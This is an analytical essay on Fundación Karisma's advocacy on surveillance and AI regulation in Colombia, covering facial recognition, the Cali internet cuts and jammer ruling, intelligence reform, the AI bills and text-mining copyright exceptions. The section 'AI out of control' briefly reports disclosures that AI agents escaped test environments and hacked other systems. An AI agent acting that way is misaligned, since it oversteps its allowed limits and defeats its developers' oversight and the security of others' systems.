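The day before the protests of 21 November 2019, the police announced that a helicopter with facial recognition would fly over Bogotá to identify violent demonstrators. Karisma found no evidence that anyone was prosecuted as a result, and it suspects the aim was to keep people at home. That suspicion is in tension with its claim elsewhere in the inventory that facial recognition has no preventive use. The technology might well deter some violence, but announcing its use can also deter peaceful protesters.

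ABIS can also make errors. It works best with sharp, well-lit images taken from the front, which crowd footage rarely provides. Karisma also warns that facial recognition tends to fail more often on women, older people and racialised people. Karisma would prefer the Registraduría to hold no facial data, but if the database stays, it wants judicial authorisation, accuracy audits and a duty to tell people that the police have identified them. These safeguards look more realistic than removing the data, and they would still let investigators check a photograph of a robbery suspect while ruling out a scan of a whole march.

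Crime prediction is another use of AI, though it does not identify anyone by itself. In 2021 the police awarded a contract for a crime prediction model, with a budget of COP 3,520 million. Karisma also lists two systems at the Attorney General's Office, Watson Machine Learning and Prisma, and one in Bogotá's security department. Karisma's main objection is that arrest records show where the police have been as well as where crime occurs, so using them to train a model may lead to more patrols, and then more arrests, in the same districts. *Armas camufladas* ("Camouflaged weapons"), by Parra, Rivera and colleagues, includes a chapter by Tania Tapia Jáuregui on PolicIA, a system meant to predict crimes for the National Police.

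### The internet cuts in Cali

Karisma's most important court victory over surveillance technology concerned signal jammers, which block communication instead of collecting it. A jammer fills a frequency with noise so that nearby phones lose their connection. Phone users cannot tell jamming from an overloaded network, so it is very hard to prove that a jammer was used.

On 4 May 2021, during the strike, internet service in Cali failed from about 4.30 p.m. until the next morning. NetBlocks, a British organisation that monitors connections worldwide, recorded temporary drops of up to 25%. The government blamed vandalism and damaged cables. But journalists from a local channel said they lost their signal on 7 and 10 May whenever they came within about a block of riot police vehicles, and regained it when they moved away. Public records also showed that the army and police owned jammers.

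Botero brought a tutela on Karisma's behalf, together with the heads of three other organisations: El Veinte, the press freedom foundation FLIP and the internet centre of the Universidad del Rosario. Two courts in Cali ruled against them because nobody had proved that the state caused the failures. The Constitutional Court reversed those rulings in *Sentencia T-372 de 2023* (2023), after a first draft by another justice failed to win a majority.

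The Court agreed that the evidence did not prove deliberate interference. It still held that the government had violated freedom of expression, assembly and association, because it had not given the public truthful and complete information about the cuts and the jammers. The Court reasoned that the state has a heightened duty to explain because citizens can hardly ever prove that someone used a jammer. This duty helps address the problem of proof, but it relies on the state to disclose conduct it may have reason to hide.

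The Court ordered the ministry for information and communications technologies (MinTIC), the Defence Ministry and the national spectrum agency to answer the public's questions within five days. It gave them six months to investigate formally, which included counting the security forces' jammers, establishing their range and finding out whether anyone had used them in Cali. In the same period they had to bring the rules on jammers into line with the Constitution. Those rules let security agencies use jammers without a permit whenever a case concerns public security.

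MinTIC's compliance was poor. The minister met the five-day deadline with a post on X, announcing an investigation and asking, as the public had, who had ordered the shutdown if there had been one. The investigation ended with MinTIC's *Resolución número 00828 del 15 de marzo de 2024* (2024), in which officials declined to assess the harm to free expression because they considered it outside their powers. They left the question of how many jammers there were to the Defence Ministry and any misuse to the spectrum agency. They checked who had held a jammer permit in Cali in 2021 and found only the prison service, but the security forces need no permit, so this check could not have identified them.

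MinTIC's report to the Court, *Informe cumplimiento sentencia T-372 de 2023* (2024), attributed the failures to power cuts, vandalism and public disorder, and stated that the ministry had no information about misuse of jammers. That statement carries little weight because MinTIC had just declared that it took no steps to look for such misuse. The official causes may well explain most of the failures, but not why the journalists' phones stopped working near police vehicles. The Court had also tried to prevent this kind of gap between the three agencies by telling any that lacked powers to bring in the others.

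On 27 March 2024, the last day of the Court's six-month deadline, MinTIC published draft rules that would forbid state bodies to use jammers in ways that limit expression, assembly or association in protests. Karisma had proposed banning jammers at protests outright. The draft comes close to that, but an officer could still argue that a particular use limited nobody's rights. The draft was also published for comment and is not binding until the ministry adopts it. By the deadline, MinTIC had carried out only part of what the Court ordered, and the central question about the jammers still depended on the Defence Ministry and the spectrum agency.

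### A deleted web page and four datasets

Karisma had less success with a tutela against a private company, which it reports losing at both levels. While researching OSINT and jammers, it had asked the company for data about suppliers of surveillance technology to the state, and the company deleted what it had published on the subject. Karisma's report does not give the judges' reasons. One difference from the Cali case is that the defendants there were public bodies with a constitutional duty to inform, whereas a tutela against a company is available only in limited situations. The defeat shows a weakness in Karisma's research from public contracts, which depends on records that others can take down.

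Negotiation produced a different kind of result. The riot police, now called the Unit for Dialogue and Maintenance of Order, keep an internal database of their operations. Karisma and Temblores, a Colombian organisation that documents police violence, spent months asking what it contained. Talks with two ministries and other groups followed, and in October 2024 the unit agreed to keep four datasets up to date on the government's open data site:

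- monthly statistics on deployments by city and on how often officers used force;
- a record of each intervention, with the munitions and vehicles used, any injuries and whether a recording exists;
- a record of attempts at dialogue, and whether officers used force afterwards;
- a half-yearly list of the training that officers received.

The second dataset is the most valuable because journalists and doctors could compare it with their own records of injuries, although the unit would still be reporting on itself. Castañeda and colleagues describe what the unit promised to publish, not data it had already released. A promise is easier to abandon than a court order, and the Cali case shows that a ministry can comply only loosely even with a court order.

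### The intelligence law

Many of these disputes stem from the 2013 law on intelligence agencies. Pressure to change it came largely from a case about the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective (CAJAR), a group of Colombian human rights lawyers whom state intelligence had spied on. Article 19, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Fundación Karisma and Privacy International filed a joint brief, *Escrito de Amici Curiae* (2022), with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In late 2023 the court ruled against Colombia and ordered it to reform the law.

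Karisma commented on a reform bill in 2023 and spoke at a public hearing, but Congress shelved the bill for lack of time. For the version filed in September 2024, Karisma served as a technical expert alongside the UN human rights office, CAJAR and the inspector general of the National Intelligence Directorate. It helped define the principles and controls for technology. Its role in the bill is easier to identify than its influence on the Inter-American Court, which also heard from others.

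According to Castañeda and colleagues, the bill would forbid agencies to buy technology from companies involved in human rights violations. For programs that break into devices, it would require controls on who sees the data and a record of each use. The bill would also ban tools that manipulate information or impersonate digital identities. This ban would probably affect Phoenix, a tool bought by police intelligence that can manage large numbers of fake accounts. It might not cover the fake accounts of the criminal investigation police, because criminal investigation has its own legislation.

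As a statutory bill, the intelligence reform bill had to pass by 20 June 2025. If it missed that date, its sponsors would have to start again with a third version, and the 2013 law would remain in force in the meantime. In 2025, Castañeda and his co-authors still listed intelligence reform among the promised laws that Congress had not passed.

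## How Karisma argues that AI should be regulated

Karisma wants Congress to regulate AI, but not through a single AI law. It gave its fullest reasons on 1 December 2023, at a hearing on statutory bill 200 of 2023. The bill would have defined AI and limited how the state and private companies could develop and use it. Fundación Karisma (2023) advised the House of Representatives to consult widely and then write a new text.

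### The argument against a single law

The testimony comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- "AI" does not mark out a clear class of programs. Karisma argued that the bill's definition was wide enough to include a pocket calculator.
- The harm a program does depends on its use. A route planner, a crime prediction model and a chatbot carry different risks, so one set of rules cannot suit them all.
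- Colombia mostly buys AI from abroad, and Colombians label data and moderate content for the companies that make it. Rules written for countries that develop AI therefore miss some of Colombia's problems.
- Congress should therefore write separate rules for particular uses, after consulting everyone with a stake in them.

Karisma considered it urgent to regulate three uses of AI: automated decisions by the state, such as those made using Sisbén; automated surveillance, including facial recognition and crime prediction; and automated decisions about working conditions. It approved of the bill's audits and human rights impact assessments, but doubted that the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, which enforces consumer and data protection law, had the capacity to carry them out.

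Karisma did not quote the definition it criticised, and a court would probably have interpreted it to exclude calculators. But *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, a commentary by the rule-of-law foundation FEDe Colombia, also found the two main AI bills of early 2024 well intentioned but too broad and, in several respects, vague. FEDe worried more about industry than about rights, fearing that the bills would overburden a young sector in which few incidents had come to light.

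Karisma also told Congress that a better definition would not solve the problem, because "AI" is a term used more in marketing and the press than in computer science. That is historically inaccurate, since researchers have used the name for their field since the 1950s. Lawmakers have also come closer to agreeing on a definition than Karisma expected. The OECD, which Colombia joined in 2020, revised its definition in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same one. Both cover machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European law excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, such as those in a pocket calculator.

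Under this narrower definition, an AI law might not cover Sisbén, one of the systems Karisma most wants Congress to regulate. Sisbén predicts income, but officials chose its formula, so a lawyer could argue that it only carries out human rules. A rule about automated welfare decisions would apply to Sisbén however the state programmed it. Sisbén is therefore a better reason to regulate by use than the calculator is.

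The premise that harm depends on use is largely right. In the ChatGPT case, the Constitutional Court's ruling depended on whether the judge had consulted the program before or after he decided. Rules for one use may also be easier to pass. In the 2025 labour reform, Congress imposed duties on delivery platforms that use automated systems, while the general AI bills failed. But separate rules leave gaps. Rules for delivery apps, for example, don't protect someone rejected for an office job by a hiring program.

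General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way. A court, a school and a hospital may all use the same model, and none of them can check how the developer trained or secured it. The law therefore has to require the developer to test the model and report its failures, whatever it is used for. Karisma asked how Colombia could limit the risks of foreign systems such as ChatGPT, but did not propose an answer. A short general law could cover developers and give everyone a right to be told the reasons for an automated decision, with separate rules for the riskiest uses. This combination is compatible with Karisma's argument.

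The premise about imports is the weakest support for separate rules. Karisma gave no figures for it, and two of its main cases, Sisbén and Rappi, are Colombian. Dependence on imports justifies rules that reach foreign developers, but a general law can do that too. Bill 043 of 2025, the main attempt at a general law since then, would have applied to any AI system with legal, economic, social or environmental effects on people in Colombia, according to the rapporteurs' report in the Gaceta del Congreso (2025). It would also have applied to systems that depend on databases, content curation or other essential inputs from Colombia, which might include foreign systems trained with Colombian labour. But the rapporteurs describe its labour chapter as a plan to retrain people whose jobs automation affects, whereas Karisma had asked for decent conditions for the people who do the data work.

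### Consultation and delay

Karisma's demand for consultation came from earlier research. In a 2022 study by Lucía Camacho Gutiérrez, Karisma compared the government's own guide to public consultation with how officials had drafted their AI documents. In most cases, officials had only invited written comments. They published no work schedule for any of the documents and did not use the state's central consultation portal. Comments on the ethical framework for AI closed on 7 October 2020, but its web page later showed a deadline in June 2021 with no record of the change. The planning department consulted better on its economic recovery policy, for which it held online working groups.

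Karisma had similar complaints about the national AI policy, CONPES 4144, which the government adopted in 2025. CONPES is the council that sets economic and social policy. Its documents set goals against which the government measures state bodies, but they do not have the force of law. Karisma took part in a consultation session in May 2024 and found it too narrow to raise its main concerns. The planning department published the draft on 6 August and allowed comments until 15 August. Karisma and nine other signatories asked for an extension to 28 August, saying that matters such as the use of personal data and state bodies' use of AI needed discussion. Karisma does not seem to have published a full commentary on the final policy.

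In 2024, members of Congress reintroduced much of bill 200 as statutory bill 154. Its title adds human rights standards and an amendment to the data protection law (Gaceta del Congreso, 2024). The change is consistent with Karisma's request that AI rules fit with that law, but others may well have asked for the same thing.

Congress then tried to merge the competing AI bills, while Karisma wanted to divide the subject. The sixth committees, which handle communications and technology, set up a subcommittee to prevent contradictions between the bills. According to a presentation published by ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, the coordinator of a bicameral AI commission supported bill 043, which three ministers and a group of legislators had filed on 28 July 2025. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* reports that the bill combined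 more than thirteen initiatives and that Congress shelved it on 19 June 2026 without a vote.

| Proposal | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bill 200 of 2023, House | Statutory | Never became law |
| Bill 154 of 2024, House | Statutory | Never became law |
| CONPES 4144 of 2025 | Government policy | Adopted |
| Bill 043 of 2025, Senate / 324 of 2025, House | Ordinary | Shelved on 19 June 2026 |
| Bills 025 (House), 065 and 138 (Senate) of 2026 | Ordinary | Awaiting first debate in early August 2026 |

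An ordinary bill can continue into the next legislative year if it has passed its first debate, as Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2026) explains. Bill 043 had not done so, and its supporters had to start again. The statement of purpose in the new bill 025 repeats much of bill 043's almost word for word. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported in late August that AI regulation was on the new De La Espriella government's agenda.

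Karisma's advice to start again therefore has a drawback, since Colombia still had no general AI law almost three years later. But consultation does not seem to have caused the delay. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, notes that Congress let the bill fail without debating it, although it had nearly eleven months to do so. Castañeda and colleagues also want consultation before sponsors file a bill. This matters most for a statutory bill, because Congress has only one year to pass it.

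Colombia already has something close to the forum that Karisma proposed. Academics from two universities run the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a roundtable on AI regulation with participants from several sectors. It may improve draft bills, but it cannot make Congress debate them. A senator responsible for another AI bill was due to speak at a 2024 session (Universidad Externado de Colombia, 2025). In March 2026 the roundtable sent Congress a collective submission on bill 043 (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, 2026), less than three months before the bill died.

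The submission omits most contributors' affiliations, and according to Universidad de los Andes, the roundtable publishes its minutes anonymously so that people can speak freely. Neither source can therefore show what Karisma thought of bill 043, and Karisma does not seem to have published its own comments on the bill.

### Risk levels or rights

Karisma probably opposed bill 043, which followed a model that Karisma had already rejected, but its view of the bill is hard to document. Castañeda and colleagues wrote that they were most concerned about the adoption of regulatory models from elsewhere, including those based on risk instead of whether people actually enjoy their fundamental rights.

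Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems into levels and sets heavier duties for the higher ones. Bill 043 had four:

- critical risk, where the bill prohibited general use because of the possible harm to human rights;
- high risk, which required impact assessments, audits and oversight;
- systems with specific transparency duties, whose operators had to tell users about the AI;
- minimal or no risk, which the bill left to self-regulation and good practice.

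The rapporteurs stated that this scheme adopted the standards of the European AI Act. In the same report, they said that the bill did not copy foreign models.

Rights-based regulation starts from what a person can demand and who must provide it. Suppose Sisbén puts a family in the wrong group. Under a purely risk-based law, the planning department might have to assess and audit the system, and Sisbén could pass because it classifies most families correctly. The family would still have no way to contest its result. A rights-based law would let the family demand an explanation and a correction, even if the system's average error was low. It would also protect people affected by a system that the regulator had mistakenly classified as low-risk.

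Rights also have a weakness, because people can only use them if they know about the decision. Few people learn that police have used software to profile them. A risk-based law can require an auditor to examine such a system before it harms anyone. The two approaches therefore work best together, and the European AI Act combines risk levels with a right to an explanation of some decisions. Karisma's contrast is too sharp if it means that Congress has to choose between the two approaches.

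Karisma viewed risk levels more favourably in 2023, when it told Congress that risk categories and an emphasis on human rights were relevant and a good starting point, though not enough for Colombia. It did not explain why it was more critical of risk levels in 2024.

The foreign origin of a rule is not much of an objection either, since Castañeda himself borrowed from Spain and Italy in his proposals for Rappi riders. Karisma has a better case on the more important question of whether Colombia has the institutions that a borrowed rule needs. The office of the Procurador General, the state's disciplinary authority, is supposed to supervise how public bodies handle personal data. Karisma told Congress that the office had never used this power, and that nobody was therefore protecting the data that state AI systems depend on. An elaborate system of audits would achieve little if the auditors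 did not act. Colombians can at least bring a tutela, which already works, although judges would still need clear rules to apply. Borrowing would also let foreign companies that already comply with European law comply with a similar Colombian law at little extra cost, an advantage that Karisma does not discuss.

Part of Karisma's objection now has support in Congress. Universidad Externado de Colombia reports that a new cross-party commission on digital policy wants AI rules that suit Colombian conditions and opposes automatically adopting foreign models. But the commission also wants rules proportionate to risk, so it has not adopted Karisma's preference for rules based on rights.

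### AI out of control

In the 2023 testimony, Karisma said the risk that AI would worsen economic insecurity, punitive policing and social inequality was more pressing in Colombia than existential dangers, such as the out-of-control AI of science fiction.

The science fiction label is out of date. Reuters reported that by December 2026, the leading American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents were far from existential, but they show that AI agents can escape the limits their developers set.

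Karisma's ranking could still be right even though the label was wrong. Sisbén already affects the benefits of millions of Colombians, and Congress can change its rules. Congress has much less influence over how an American company tests its models. The ranking is therefore reasonable if it is about where Colombian law can do the most good now, but Karisma gave no argument to support it as a ranking of how much harm each danger could do.

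Its premise about imports also makes loss of control a Colombian concern, because a country that relies on foreign AI is exposed to failures that begin abroad. An AI agent that breaks into computers could do so across borders. The Sanitas cyberattack was not the work of an AI agent, but it showed how much harm such a break-in can do. Castañeda and colleagues called it urgent to create a digital security agency that could respond to threats and incidents. Such an agency would help with attacks by both people and AI agents, so Congress can create one before settling the ranking.

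### Copyright and text mining

Karisma wants tighter rules for most uses of AI, but looser copyright rules for copying works to analyse them. Text and data mining software looks for patterns in large collections of text, images or other material. It usually has to copy the works first, and copying normally requires the copyright holder's permission, even if no person reads the copy. A historian using this software to study a million newspaper articles might need permission from every publisher.

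Fundación Karisma told Congress that Colombian law has no clear copyright exception for text and data mining, which leaves researchers who do it outside the law. It asked for one in any law meant to encourage AI development or research. In a 2023 publication on AI and copyright, it argued that the lack of such exceptions puts most of Latin America at a great disadvantage in research and innovation with AI. It wants researchers there to have the same opportunities as those in the United States and the European Union. The EU has had text and data mining exceptions since 2019, while American courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use.

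Authors, publishers and other rights holders object that AI companies copy whole works to make products that compete with the originals. They argue that a broad copyright exception would let these companies use works for free that they could license. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on such grounds in the same month as Karisma's testimony. In Colombia, one bill proposed guidelines for training AI and compulsory collective management for some uses of protected works. Under collective management, an organisation licenses works on behalf of many authors and shares out the payments.

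The dispute depends largely on who may use the exception. An exception only for non-commercial research would meet most of Karisma's case and do authors little harm, provided that companies cannot fund a university to collect works and then use the collection themselves. The authors' objection is much stronger if the exception also covers commercial training. Karisma mentions both AI development and research in its testimony, so it is unclear whether it wants commercial training covered. Its work at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) concentrates on research.

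Whether Karisma wants the exception to cover commercial training also matters because Google and Meta, which supply a small share of its income, train AI models and would gain from a broad exception. They probably did not buy Karisma's position, since access to knowledge was Carolina Botero's original field and the cause behind the Diego Gómez campaign. Karisma also supports fairer pay for artists on digital platforms, which could cost Google money through YouTube. Karisma could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating its position on commercial training.

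### Work at the United Nations and WIPO

Karisma argued for the research exception at WIPO, the UN agency where states negotiate copyright treaties. As an observer, it can contribute to debates there but not vote. In 2023 it commented on a study of the copyright problems that research centres face, and presented its case to Colombia's copyright office and its diplomatic mission in Geneva. It also helped train delegates, mainly from Latin America and Africa, at a seminar on music markets and artists' pay. American University, one of Karisma's project funders, organised delegate training that year with the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

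Fundación Karisma says that through this work it and its allies kept the debate open and made Latin American delegations more aware of the case for an exception, but it does not claim to have changed a treaty or a national law. In their report on 2024, Castañeda and colleagues were still waiting for Colombia to adapt its copyright law to digital research and education.

Karisma also contributed to the sections on AI regulation in two sets of comments on the UN Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that member states adopted in September 2024. It worked on one set with the Alsur coalition and on the other with Global Partners Digital, one of its funders. Karisma's annual report says that the comments "were received" but does not identify any passage they changed.

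At the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed meeting of governments, companies and civil society, Karisma helped the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence write recommendations on AI governance. The forum published the recommendations on its website, but governments do not have to follow them.
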